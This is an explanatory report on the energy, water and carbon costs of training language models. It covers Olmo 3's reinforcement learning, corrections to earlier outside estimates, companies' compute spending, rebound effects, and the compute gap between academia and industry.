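The rows cover somewhat different work. BLOOM's development includes evaluation and smaller models that BigScience released, and the Noor and Olmo 3 rows leave out data preparation. Even so, a project's development share seems to depend heavily on how much its team chose to investigate. Total GPU-hours for these four projects were between 1.3 and 5.6 times those of the final runs, so it isn't safe to estimate one project's total by applying another's multiplier to its final run.

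### Why reasoning models take more energy to train

The 32-billion-parameter Think and Instruct versions share some training stages. After those, post-training took 98 MWh for Think and 5.7 MWh for Instruct, a 17-fold difference. Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the difference. During this stage, one group of GPUs (the generator) generates answers to problems with checkable solutions, and another group (the trainer) uses the results to adjust the weights.

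Generating answers takes much longer than training on them. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, but the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could be as long as 32,768. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and the trainer's GPUs sat idle about 75% of the time. The generator used 87% of the energy in Think's separate post-training. Over the whole process, the trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 0.56 billion for Instruct.

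The team had already removed some waste, for example by starting new answers as soon as short ones finished instead of waiting for the longest in the batch, which avoided an estimated 54% loss. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests, compared with the models just before that stage.

The factor of 17 does not hold for all reasoning models. At 7 billion parameters, Think's post-training used only 1.8 times as much energy as Instruct's, even though the trainer processed 13 times as many tokens for Think. Both 32-billion-parameter versions also went through the same fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, which used 25 MWh. Counting that stage for both reduces the ratio from 17 to 4. The generator's energy is an estimate, calculated by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed 600 watts. In GPU-hours, the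 ratio between the two versions is 13.5.

Olmo 3 Think's separate post-training also used little energy compared with the 1,423 MWh used to pretrain the model. Reinforcement learning uses a large share of the compute only when development is included, and it then accounts for 17% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours.

### Water used at power stations

For both OLMo and Olmo 3, the researchers estimated water use rather than metering it. They multiplied electricity use by the litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, adding a figure for cooling the data centre to one for generating the power. They set the cooling figure to zero because their data centres circulate the same water in a closed loop. Power stations therefore account for all the water counted, apart from a little for making chips, and they consume it mostly through evaporation.

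The estimates of water consumed in power generation use published regional averages of 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour for the cluster in Texas and 3.10 for the one in Iowa. Pretraining OLMo 2 13B in Iowa emitted about twice as much carbon dioxide as pretraining OLMo 2 7B in Texas, but consumed more than four times as much water. If the Olmo 3 team had used the same amount of electricity in Iowa, it would have consumed about 38,000 kL of water instead of 15,887, but its emissions would have risen by only about 6%.

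The OLMo team trained an early 7-billion-parameter model on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power. The 2025 account lists zero emissions and zero water for the 149 MWh used. The water figure is clearly too low because hydroelectric plants lose water to evaporation, as Morrison and colleagues themselves explain.

In the 2026 paper, Morrison and colleagues argue that regulators who want to save water should set standards for cooling and power generation instead of targeting AI workloads. Water use for identical work differed by a factor of 2.4 between Texas and Iowa, which supports their argument. Once a team has chosen its data centre, however, its water use is proportional to its electricity use, and cancelling an experiment saves both.

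### What the meters leave out

The OLMo and Olmo 3 totals are not directly comparable because the researchers changed their method. In 2025 they counted the GPUs' electricity and the data centre's overhead, and in 2026 they added the 1.74 multiplier for other equipment. Applying the same multiplier to the older account raises its emissions from 493 tonnes to about 840. With this adjustment, emissions grew about fivefold between the two projects instead of the roughly eightfold that Morrison and colleagues report, and water use grew a little more than threefold instead of sixfold. Without the generated training data, which the first account did not cover, emissions grew about fourfold.

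Newkirk and colleagues' measurements provide a rough check on the factor of 1.74. Their highest average was about 7.8 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server alone. Olmo 3 32B's GPUs averaged 649 watts during pretraining, so the factor implies about 9.0 kilowatts for each eight-GPU server and its share of other equipment. The factor is therefore plausible if switches, storage and other shared equipment drew more than a kilowatt per server. If that equipment drew almost nothing, Olmo 3's electricity total is at least a sixth too high.

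The estimate for generating training data is weaker. The team counted each of the two processors on a Frontier chip as a GPU and assumed that it drew 200 watts. The reported 675 tonnes also matches a calculation that uses the overhead and carbon intensity of the Texas cluster, although Frontier has its own cooling system and power supply.

Even metered figures can contain accounting errors. For OLMo 2 13B, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists 257 MWh of GPU energy, and the 2025 account lists 230 MWh. The ratio between them is 1.12, the same as the Iowa data centre's PUE, so one of the papers probably applied that correction in the wrong place. Both papers report emissions of 101 tonnes. If 230 MWh is the correct reading at the GPUs, the emissions should be about 90 tonnes.

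Manufacturing emissions are the least certain item. Without figures from Nvidia, Luccioni and colleagues started with the 2,500 kg disclosed by the maker of a similar server, then added 150 kg for each of eight GPUs, a figure they described as a lower bound. The OLMo team applied the resulting 3,700 kg to servers with a newer generation of GPU, and the Olmo 3 account uses the same hourly rate. Because all three accounts rely on the same estimate, their agreement is not evidence that it is right. An error would matter most where electricity is clean. If the true figure were twice as high, BLOOM's training total would rise by 22% and Olmo 3's by 4%.

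None of these totals includes the use of the finished models. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on 16 rented GPUs for 18 days, where it answered about 558 requests an hour, and estimated emissions of about 19 kg a day. At that rate, use would take about three and a half years to match the 24.7 tonnes from the GPUs' work in training. According to the 2025 account, use of OLMo 2 7B would match its training after between 1 billion and 21 billion requests, depending mainly on how many requests the GPU handles at once.

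### Extra seeds beside the development budget

Repeating Olmo 3 32B's pretraining with four more seeds would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours, less than the 6.85 million that the team spent on development. The extra runs would cost $8.4 million at $2 an hour. They would emit about 1,900 tonnes of CO2 and increase the GPU-hours for training and experiments by half. The five runs would give the first estimate of run-to-run variance at this size, but a rough one, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

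The team needed its experiments to develop the recipe, so it could not simply have replaced them with repeat runs using different random seeds. Smaller repeats would have been easier to fit into the development budget. Four more pretraining runs of the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 940,000 GPU-hours, or 14% of that budget. Four more rounds of the separate post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Think model would take about 390,000 GPU-hours, or 6%, and would measure the variance of reinforcement learning.

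The Allen Institute has repeated training runs when doing so improved its models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the team ran the mid-training of OLMo 2 32B three times on 100 billion tokens each, with different data orders, and once more on 300 billion tokens. It then averaged the weights of the four copies to make the released model. Testing the three equal-length copies separately would estimate how much results vary with data order in mid-training, without further training. In post-training for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the team searched for hyperparameters with one seed and then trained with up to four seeds at the chosen settings.

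## Outside estimates of the largest training runs and of AI's total footprint

Companies that train the largest models rarely publish their GPU-hours or electricity use. Outsiders estimate these figures from research papers, press releases, prices and stock-market filings. Occasionally, a company later publishes enough to check an estimate.

### The architecture search of 2019

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that an automated search over network designs at Google had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, the figure behind their comparison with five cars. The search started from the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and found a more efficient version called the Evolved Transformer. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.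 Their team, from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, included the researchers who had run the search and had records that Strubell and colleagues lacked.

The original estimate multiplied four numbers:

8 chips × 979,000,000 training steps × 0.00028 hours per step × 0.2855 pounds per chip-hour ≈ 626,000 pounds

Strubell and colleagues used the right number of steps, which Google's paper had reported as the total for about 15,000 candidate networks, but they overestimated the size of the candidates. They assumed that Google had trained each one as a full-size Transformer on eight GPUs. Google had instead run proxy experiments with a smaller network and one eighth as much data per step, so that each candidate fitted on a single chip. Its paper described this in a different section from the step count, and Patterson and colleagues agree that the necessary details were scattered.

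The table applies the corrections one at a time. TPUs are Google's own training chips.

| Input | Original assumption | What Google did | Emissions after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None corrected | | | 284 tonnes |
| Time per step | 0.00028 hours (large network) | 0.00012 hours (smaller network) | 122 tonnes |
| Chips per candidate | 8 | 1 | 15.2 tonnes |
| Hardware | 117,780 hours on P100 GPUs at 189 watts | 32,633 hours on TPUs at 208 watts | 4.6 tonnes |
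| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 3.2 tonnes |

Carbon intensity hardly matters here, because Google's electricity in Georgia was almost exactly as carbon-intensive as the American average.

Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, while Patterson and colleagues calculated what it emitted at Google. The estimate was 88 times too high for Google. A factor of 18.7 came from a misunderstanding about the network and the number of chips, and the remaining factor of 4.7 came from the difference in hardware and data centre. The estimate was therefore about 19 times too high for the average laboratory it described.

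Even the factor of 19 may be too large, because the original estimate used too low a figure for power. Patterson and colleagues measured a P100 GPU training a similar network and found that it and its share of the surrounding equipment drew 296 watts, not 189. At that power, the search would have emitted about 24 tonnes in an average data centre, and the original estimate would have been about 12 times too high.

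Some news reports also presented the search's emissions as those of training one model. Training the original large Transformer emitted about 0.14 tonnes each time, even on the older GPUs in an average data centre. A search is more like design work, since many later models can use its result. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times the search's emissions. That implies it cut energy use by a third. They measured a 25% saving on translation, which would mean 32 tonnes saved for Meena, still ten times the search's emissions. Both figures assume that Google would otherwise have trained an equally good Meena with the older design.

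### What a good estimate needs

Patterson and colleagues also estimated the electricity for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had published the operation count, 3.14 × 10²³, and privately supplied the speed and power of its GPUs and the data centre's PUE:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (24.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 3,600) ≈ 3.55 million GPU-hours

3.55 million GPU-hours × 330 watts × 1.10 ≈ 1,287 MWh

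The measured speed matters most of these inputs. The manufacturer rated the GPU at 125 × 10¹² operations per second, and using that rating would have underestimated the electricity fivefold. Patterson and colleagues took the number of GPUs, 10,000, from an Nvidia press release and pointed out that it did not affect the result. Running 10,000 GPUs for 15 days uses as much electricity as running 1,000 for 150.

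The carbon estimate for GPT-3, 552 tonnes, is weaker than the electricity estimate. Patterson and colleagues multiplied the electricity estimate by the average carbon intensity of American electricity because they had no carbon intensity figure for the Microsoft data centre that OpenAI used.

They also tested two public carbon calculators on models whose emissions they had already worked out from known hardware and running times. The calculators' estimates ranged from 0.53 to 2.42 times those figures. An outsider who knows the hardware, the hours and the approximate location can therefore expect to be within a factor of two or three. Errors are much larger when the outsider has to guess what the developer ran. The Google and Berkeley researchers wrote in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) that outside estimates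 had been off by factors of 100 to 100,000.

### GPT-4 and Grok 4

OpenAI did not publish an operation count for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* starts from an estimate of 57 million GPU-hours, based on Epoch AI's database of models. It adds the power drawn by the rest of each server and assumes a PUE of 1.2 and the average carbon intensity of American electricity. It estimates that training used 32.8 GWh, about 25 times the figure for GPT-3, and caused 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, including 3,300 from making the hardware.

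The study compares its estimate of 15,000 tonnes with an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes and describes the two as very close. The earlier estimate covered only electricity, so the study's comparable figure is 12,200 tonnes. Neither estimate used OpenAI's records, and they could agree because they share a wrong assumption.

The 3,300 tonnes for manufacturing is about 58 grams per GPU-hour. Morrison and colleagues used about 13 grams for Olmo 3, with a newer type of GPU. This gap of more than fourfold is too large to attribute to the different chips without further evidence, because each estimate also depends on assumptions about how long servers last and how busy they are.

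Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 used about 310 GWh, more than nine times the GPT-4 estimate and about 218 times what pretraining Olmo 3 32B used. Epoch AI also estimates that the power needed for the largest training runs has roughly doubled each year. Electricity use can grow faster than power if the runs also last longer. The estimates rise about 240-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or nearly threefold a year, but this rate depends heavily on which two models are compared.

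### Claude's training compute

Developers seldom comment on outside estimates. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world at their release. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that some took considerably less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

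One outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, revised a guess in public in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had put the compute for Claude Opus 4 and its updates at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the steps show how such an estimate can go wrong. The starting point was what Anthropic charges for each token and how much profit it makes. From these, Nesov inferred how many parameters the model uses per token. The next step was an assumption about how many training tokens there were for each parameter. With N parameters and r tokens per parameter, the rule of six from pretraining becomes

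compute ≈ 6 × r × N²

With 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Halving the token ratio halved the estimate, and cutting the parameters by less than a third roughly halved it again, because compute grows with the square of the parameter count when the token ratio is fixed.

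The implied number of GPUs fell from about 50,000 to 25,000, a smaller drop than in the operation count, because Nesov now thinks Anthropic probably used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which current chips take about twice as long to process. An estimate can therefore overstate the operation count by a factor of four but overstate cost and electricity by only about a factor of two.

The revised numbers are still guesses, and other combinations would also fit. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its 2026 models, so some runs could have been larger. Nesov thinks the company's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

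A run at the limit of 10²⁶ would cost between $120 million and $560 million by Denain and Wu's cost formula. It would use about 134 GWh at the energy efficiency of Olmo 3 32B's pretraining, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Both conversions are rough because Anthropic uses different chips.

### How companies divide their compute spending

Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These shares combine disclosed numbers with outside estimates. MiniMax and Z.ai reported their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI's total, about $5 billion in 2024, is an Epoch AI estimate.

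None of these totals gives the cost of the final runs, so Denain and Wu added up the estimated compute of the models each company released and converted it to dollars. They counted releases over a period that started and ended one quarter later than the spending period, because research spending comes before a release. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, prices and any unpublished operation counts.

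MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is probably too low, since Denain and Wu removed the cost of training the video models but could not remove the cost of the research behind them. Z.ai's 12.3% share may be too high, because its research total includes fees paid to outside computing providers but leaves out the machines it owns.

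Reinforcement learning adds another uncertainty. The main text of the analysis assumes that chips sustain 5% to 20% of their peak speed during this stage, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%, which would make the same operations two to five times as expensive. Denain and Wu also caution that they compare spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

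Despite these problems, final runs still appear to account for less than half of research spending. MiniMax's final runs would have to cost more than twice the central estimate to reach half of its research spending, and the other two companies' final runs would have to cost at least four times their central estimates.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a newer total for compute spending, but no figure for final runs. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Less than a third went to serving customers and most went to research and development, which therefore took at least $4.45 billion. At the expensive end of Denain and Wu's range, one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would account for at most 13% of that. Anthropic trains several models a year, so the combined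 share of its final runs could be higher. The company has started to publish some information on how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Training within AI, and AI within data centres

Estimates of AI's footprint are often based on the electricity use of all data centres, which also run websites, banks, video streaming and company databases. The International Energy Agency put the total at about 415 TWh in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. The consultancy Gartner estimated 448 TWh for 2025 and attributed 93 TWh of that, about a fifth, to servers built for AI. One TWh is 1,000 GWh, so Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 0.07% of the data-centre total, or 0.3% of the amount attributed to AI servers.

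The number of AI chips provides a rough check on the 93 TWh. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the type of GPU that trained Olmo 3. If each H100 equivalent drew as much power as one of Olmo 3's GPUs, with the same allowances for other equipment and cooling, the stock would use about 237 TWh in a year of continuous use. The real figure is probably well below that, since many newer chips do more work per watt and some chips sit idle. The stock was also smaller for most of 2025, and such growth can make a single percentage for AI's share of data-centre electricity outdated within months.

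Besides training models, AI servers run finished ones for users, which engineers call inference. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues cited an Nvidia estimate that inference made up 80% to 90% of the machine-learning workload, and a similar claim by Amazon. The split is very different at companies that develop the largest models. Anthropic, for example, spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving customers. The figures are compatible because Nvidia and Amazon were describing the many businesses that run models without training large ones. Applying the 90% figure to a company like Anthropic would greatly understate the share of its compute that goes to research.

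The best-known developers do not account for most AI computing either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if all of that had gone to research, and final runs had taken the same 9.6% share as in 2024, OpenAI's final runs would have used less than 1.5% of the world's AI compute. The true figure is lower because OpenAI also uses compute to serve hundreds of millions of users.

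These estimates depend on working out who uses which chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five developers and counts the compute they use rather than the chips they own, because some rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. Adding a developer's rented chips to the cloud company's total would count them twice. The public estimates also combine research, training and inference, so they cannot give a worldwide figure for training alone.

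The balance between training and use also affects how much training energy is justified. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 10% of its lifetime energy in training and 90% in use. If doubling the training energy cut the energy for use by 20%, the total would still fall, from 100 units to 92 (20 for training and 72 for use). Training's share of the total therefore doesn't show whether the training was efficient or wasteful.

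### The forecast of a plateau

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues forecast that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then fall if the whole field adopted four practices. Together, these practices could reduce energy use by up to 100 times and emissions by up to 1,000 times. They concern the choice of network design, chip, data centre and data centre location, whose effects the group had measured in their 2021 paper.

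Their worked example from 2021 compares the original Transformer on P100 GPUs in an average American data centre with the Evolved Transformer on TPUs at Google's data centre in Iowa. Electricity use fell from 316 to 30 kWh, and emissions fell by a factor of 57. Much of the reduction in emissions depends on an accounting choice. The local grid in Iowa emitted 0.478 kg per kWh, more than the American average, but Google bought wind power on that grid and subtracted it hour by hour, which left 0.080 kg. Without that subtraction, emissions fell by a factor of 9.5. Google's purchases may well have led to new wind farms, but they did not change the electricity that reached the data centre.

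Data centres' energy use had also nearly plateaued before. Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres increased their computing capacity by 550% but their energy use by only 6%, according to research that Patterson and colleagues cite. Companies were moving from small server rooms to large, efficient data centres, which could offset rapid growth in computing only while that shift continued.

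*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimated that the energy, carbon emissions and metal use of training notable models grew exponentially up to 2025. The study needed each model's training time, which it could find or estimate for only 234 of the 897 models in Epoch AI's database. For its other inputs, it used the hardware's rated power and the average electricity mix of the developer's country. The same assumption about electricity produced the estimate of 220 tonnes for BLOOM's emissions.

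Such errors make individual estimates unreliable but probably did not create the trend. When the researchers varied the assumed utilisation between 20% and 35%, average emissions changed by at most 17%, while the models in the sample differ by many orders of magnitude. Release date explained only about a third of the variation in energy use, because developers kept releasing small models alongside much larger ones.

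The study tracks the footprint of individual training runs, whereas Patterson and colleagues forecast the total for the field. Total emissions could fall while the largest runs grew if developers trained far fewer models, but the study found no sign of this. It also cites the 2022 paper's own evidence that AI had accounted for a constant share of Google's energy use while the company's total rose, which means AI's energy use had been rising too.

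The field as a whole never adopted the four practices, which defenders of the forecast could point out. But the developers of the largest models have adopted much more efficient chips and data centres, and their electricity use still rose.

Cleaner electricity would delay the growth in emissions without stopping it. In the study's simulation, emissions rose even with carbon intensity falling 25% a year from 2019. If the energy used by the largest runs doubles each year, a 25% annual fall in carbon intensity leaves emissions growing by 50% a year, and holding them steady would take a 50% fall. Even the cleanest grids emit 15 to 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with the American average of 429 in 2020. Moving from that average to the cleanest grids would reduce emissions by a factor of 21 to 29, but annual doubling of energy use would cancel the reduction in less than five years.

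### Rebound

Rebound is the increase in use that follows when something becomes more efficient. If a new chip halves the energy per operation, the same training run takes half as much electricity. But if the developer responds by using four times as many operations, the new run takes twice as much as the old one.

Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 3.4 times as many operations as pretraining GPT-3, but only 11% more electricity (1,423 MWh compared with 1,287 MWh). Five years of better hardware had made each operation more than three times as efficient, but the extra computation used up the whole saving. The two models came from different organisations, so this comparison cannot show that better chips caused anyone to train a larger model.

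The wider evidence for rebound has the same weakness. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* found that models trained on more efficient chips tended to use more energy. But while chips were becoming more efficient, AI companies were also raising far more money, which would have led them to train larger models anyway. The paper describes its results only as consistent with rebound. To establish the cause, researchers would have to estimate how much computing developers would have bought if efficiency had not improved.

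The study's measure of software efficiency, training compute per parameter, is harder to defend. By this measure, Olmo 3 32B is about 18 times less efficient than GPT-3, because its developers trained a model with less than a fifth as many parameters on far more text. A smaller model takes less energy each time someone uses it, so developers may choose a high ratio to save energy later, and that choice raises the ratio just as waste would.

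Replacing chips more often can also move emissions from the power station to the factory. The study estimates that manufacturing accounts for a median of 23% of a training run's carbon footprint and nearly all its use of scarce metals. Newer graphics cards take more energy and material to make than older ones, and a company that replaces working cards early gets fewer hours of training from that energy and material.

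Anthropic's figures suggest that savings on final runs can also pay for other computing. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and McCandlish attributed many recent improvements in capability to better algorithms rather than more compute. Yet Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Part of that growth comes from a rapid increase in customers, and spending is only an indirect measure of electricity use. But most of the spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, where a more efficient training method lets a team run more experiments for the same money. A company can make every training run more efficient and still use more electricity each year, unless something else limits the total,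 such as a carbon price or a shortage of power.

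## Surveys and publication records on who can afford which research

Companies such as Anthropic spend billions of dollars a year on compute, while a university researcher typically has access to a few GPUs. Surveys show what researchers can train with that hardware, and publication records show what they study, but neither directly shows which studies they gave up for lack of compute.

### What university researchers have

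*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Most could use one to eight GPUs for an experiment, and a typical respondent could use four for several days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run a job across several machines. Only 10%, or about five people, could use the H100, then the newest data-centre GPU.

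Access to GPUs varied widely around the averages. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 data-centre GPUs.

Using the university's own machines makes financial sense. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at under $200,000. Reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years would have cost about $650,000. With continuous use over those five years, buying costs at most $0.57 per GPU-hour and renting about $1.85. However, the purchase price excludes electricity and staff, and a machine that sits idle half the time costs twice as much per useful hour.

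The survey is small, and the researchers recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, so people unhappy with their access to GPUs may have been more likely to answer. Two thirds of respondents rated their access at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, though a 3 meant they could run many, but not all, of the experiments they wanted.

Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still used this survey to describe what academics have. Its newer figures are about money and suggest that the gap between universities is growing. Median research spending at PhD-granting computing departments in the US rose by about half between 2020 and 2025. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million but hardly changed at the 25th. The National Science Foundation, a major public funder, approved 19% of proposals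 in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26%. These figures cover many fields besides AI, and a department can spend more without buying GPUs.

### How long pretraining takes on academic hardware

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long training would take on academic hardware. For each combination of model and GPUs, they timed a few training steps and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original recipe. They tested nearly 3,000 configurations this way in about 2,000 GPU-hours.

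Four A100s would need 41 days to pretrain Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, with default software settings, and 18 days with the best settings. The 18-day run would take 72 GPU-days, while the original developers used 192. The savings came from faster versions of standard operations and from methods that free up memory, which lets each GPU process more examples at once. The training recipe stays the same. The best combination of memory-saving methods was 2.3 times as fast as the median combination, which was slower than using none.

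The table shows the best times for five sizes of Pythia, with hardware prices from September 2024. The last column is the time to compare two recipes with five seeds each.

| Parameters | Two gaming cards ($4,000) | Four A100s ($85,000) | Eight H100s ($250,000) | Ten runs on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 days | 3 days | 1 day | 1 month |
| 410 million | 69 days | 12 days | 3 days | 4 months |
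| 1 billion | 109 days | 18 days | 4 days | 6 months |
| 2.8 billion | 2.8 years | 71 days | 15 days | 2 years |
| 6.9 billion | 20 years | 170 days | 32 days | 5 years |

A university group with four A100s could measure run-to-run variance at the sizes that *PolyPythias* covered if it could use the GPUs for months instead of days. At 6.9 billion parameters, even a single run would take almost half a year. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took as many GPU-hours as eight H100s would provide in 15 years.

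These times are optimistic because they leave out crashes, testing and the wait for a free GPU, which one respondent said could take up to two or three days. Developers also train small models on far more text than they used to. OLMo-1B was trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B, so training it on four A100s would take about six months, compared with 18 days for Pythia-1B.

Only 17% of respondents reported pretraining experiments, all with models under 1 billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues think that more academics could do such work but don't try because they don't know how long it would take. Their measurements support this for models of up to about 1 billion parameters, but above that the hardware is the obstacle.

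They also give an example of what the field loses when few groups can run controlled experiments. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images with captions. Researchers at first credited its success to its contrastive loss, a training objective that rewards correct matches and penalises wrong ones. In 2023, controlled experiments showed that this objective contributed less than researchers had thought. The example supports the case for controlled experiments better than the case for universities, since researchers at Google DeepMind ran the 2023 experiments.

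### What published papers used

For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as "large language model" and found 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. The abstract's figure of 6,517 also includes 751 papers that the ICLR conference rejected or the authors withdrew, and excludes 123 duplicates. Foundation models were the subject of 2% of the accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024.

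GPT-4o mini, a language model, extracted the hardware details from the papers. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs throughout the three years. Meanwhile, the world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Individual GPUs also became faster over this period, so the same number of GPUs provided more compute.

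A project's compute depends on how long its GPUs run as well as how many it uses. Four GPUs provide 96 GPU-hours in a day but about 11,800 in 123 days, the median project length in the survey.

### What papers leave out

Only about 16.5% of the papers stated how many GPUs the researchers had used. Some of the rest may have had nothing to state, because their authors only sent questions to a commercial model. The extraction tool also probably missed some counts. It found them in 116 of the surveyed papers, but Hao and colleagues were able to compare published counts with authors' answers for 140. (The paper says that human checkers found counts in 172 papers. That is exactly the number of papers for which the authors gave a count but the tool found none, so the sentence probably has the two groups reversed.)

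In 65 of those 140 cases (46%), the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. In 21 cases (15%) the author had used fewer, and in the other 54 the numbers matched. Some authors explained that they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper. Others had used several groups of GPUs and described only the one that ran most of the experiments.

The 46% may not hold for the whole field. Among surveyed papers whose authors gave a GPU count, the tool found one in 40%, compared with 16.5% of all papers, so the people who answered the survey were unusually open about their hardware. The comparison also doesn't show how much compute is missing, because it covers the number of GPUs but not how long they ran. In *OpenMHC*, which disclosed its hours, experiments left out of the results took more GPU-hours than the reported ones.

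This gap affects anyone who uses published papers to plan a project. A student who reads that a result took four GPUs may not learn that finding the right settings took sixteen.

### Hardware and citations

Hao and colleagues then compared the hardware with the number of citations each paper had received by March 2025. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while the hardware's total speed, measured in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), correlated more strongly. This makes sense, because a count treats every GPU as equal. Khandelwal and colleagues put an RTX 3090 gaming card at about 70 trillion operations per second and an A100 at about 310. Neither GPU count nor total speed includes running time, so they don't measure a project's total compute.

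This correlation could arise even if compute doesn't make research better. Well-known institutions own faster hardware, and other researchers are more likely to read and cite their papers. Success also brings in grants that pay for GPUs, so causation may also run from citations to compute. Hao and colleagues mention reputation, institutional resources and professional networks as possible influences. Their data also come from the minority of papers that disclose their hardware, and those may differ from the rest.

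The paper's introduction links more GPUs to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, but the evidence for this is weak. Only ICLR publishes its rejected papers. Accepted papers there used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Reviewers may favor large experiments, but these data give little reason to think the effect is large.

### Who publishes papers and who builds models

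Academics still write most AI papers. According to Stanford HAI, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11.5%. Hao and colleagues examined accepted and rejected foundation-model papers and found that the senior author was an academic on about 74% of them and worked in industry on about 22%. Counting only the senior author probably overstates how much of this work universities did alone. For example, a paper whose student author used a company's computers during an internship counts as academic if a professor's name comes last.

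The shares are reversed for leading models. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified in 2025, companies built 87 (91.6%) and universities built one. Companies and universities built five together, and other organisations built two. Epoch AI's staff choose these models for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. Reaching the state of the art often takes a great deal of compute, and a discovery about how training works may not produce a notable model, so the companies' share of these models is a poor measure of how much they advance knowledge.

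In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took about 650 notable models and left out those that qualified only through wide use, since that criterion favours companies. Of the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

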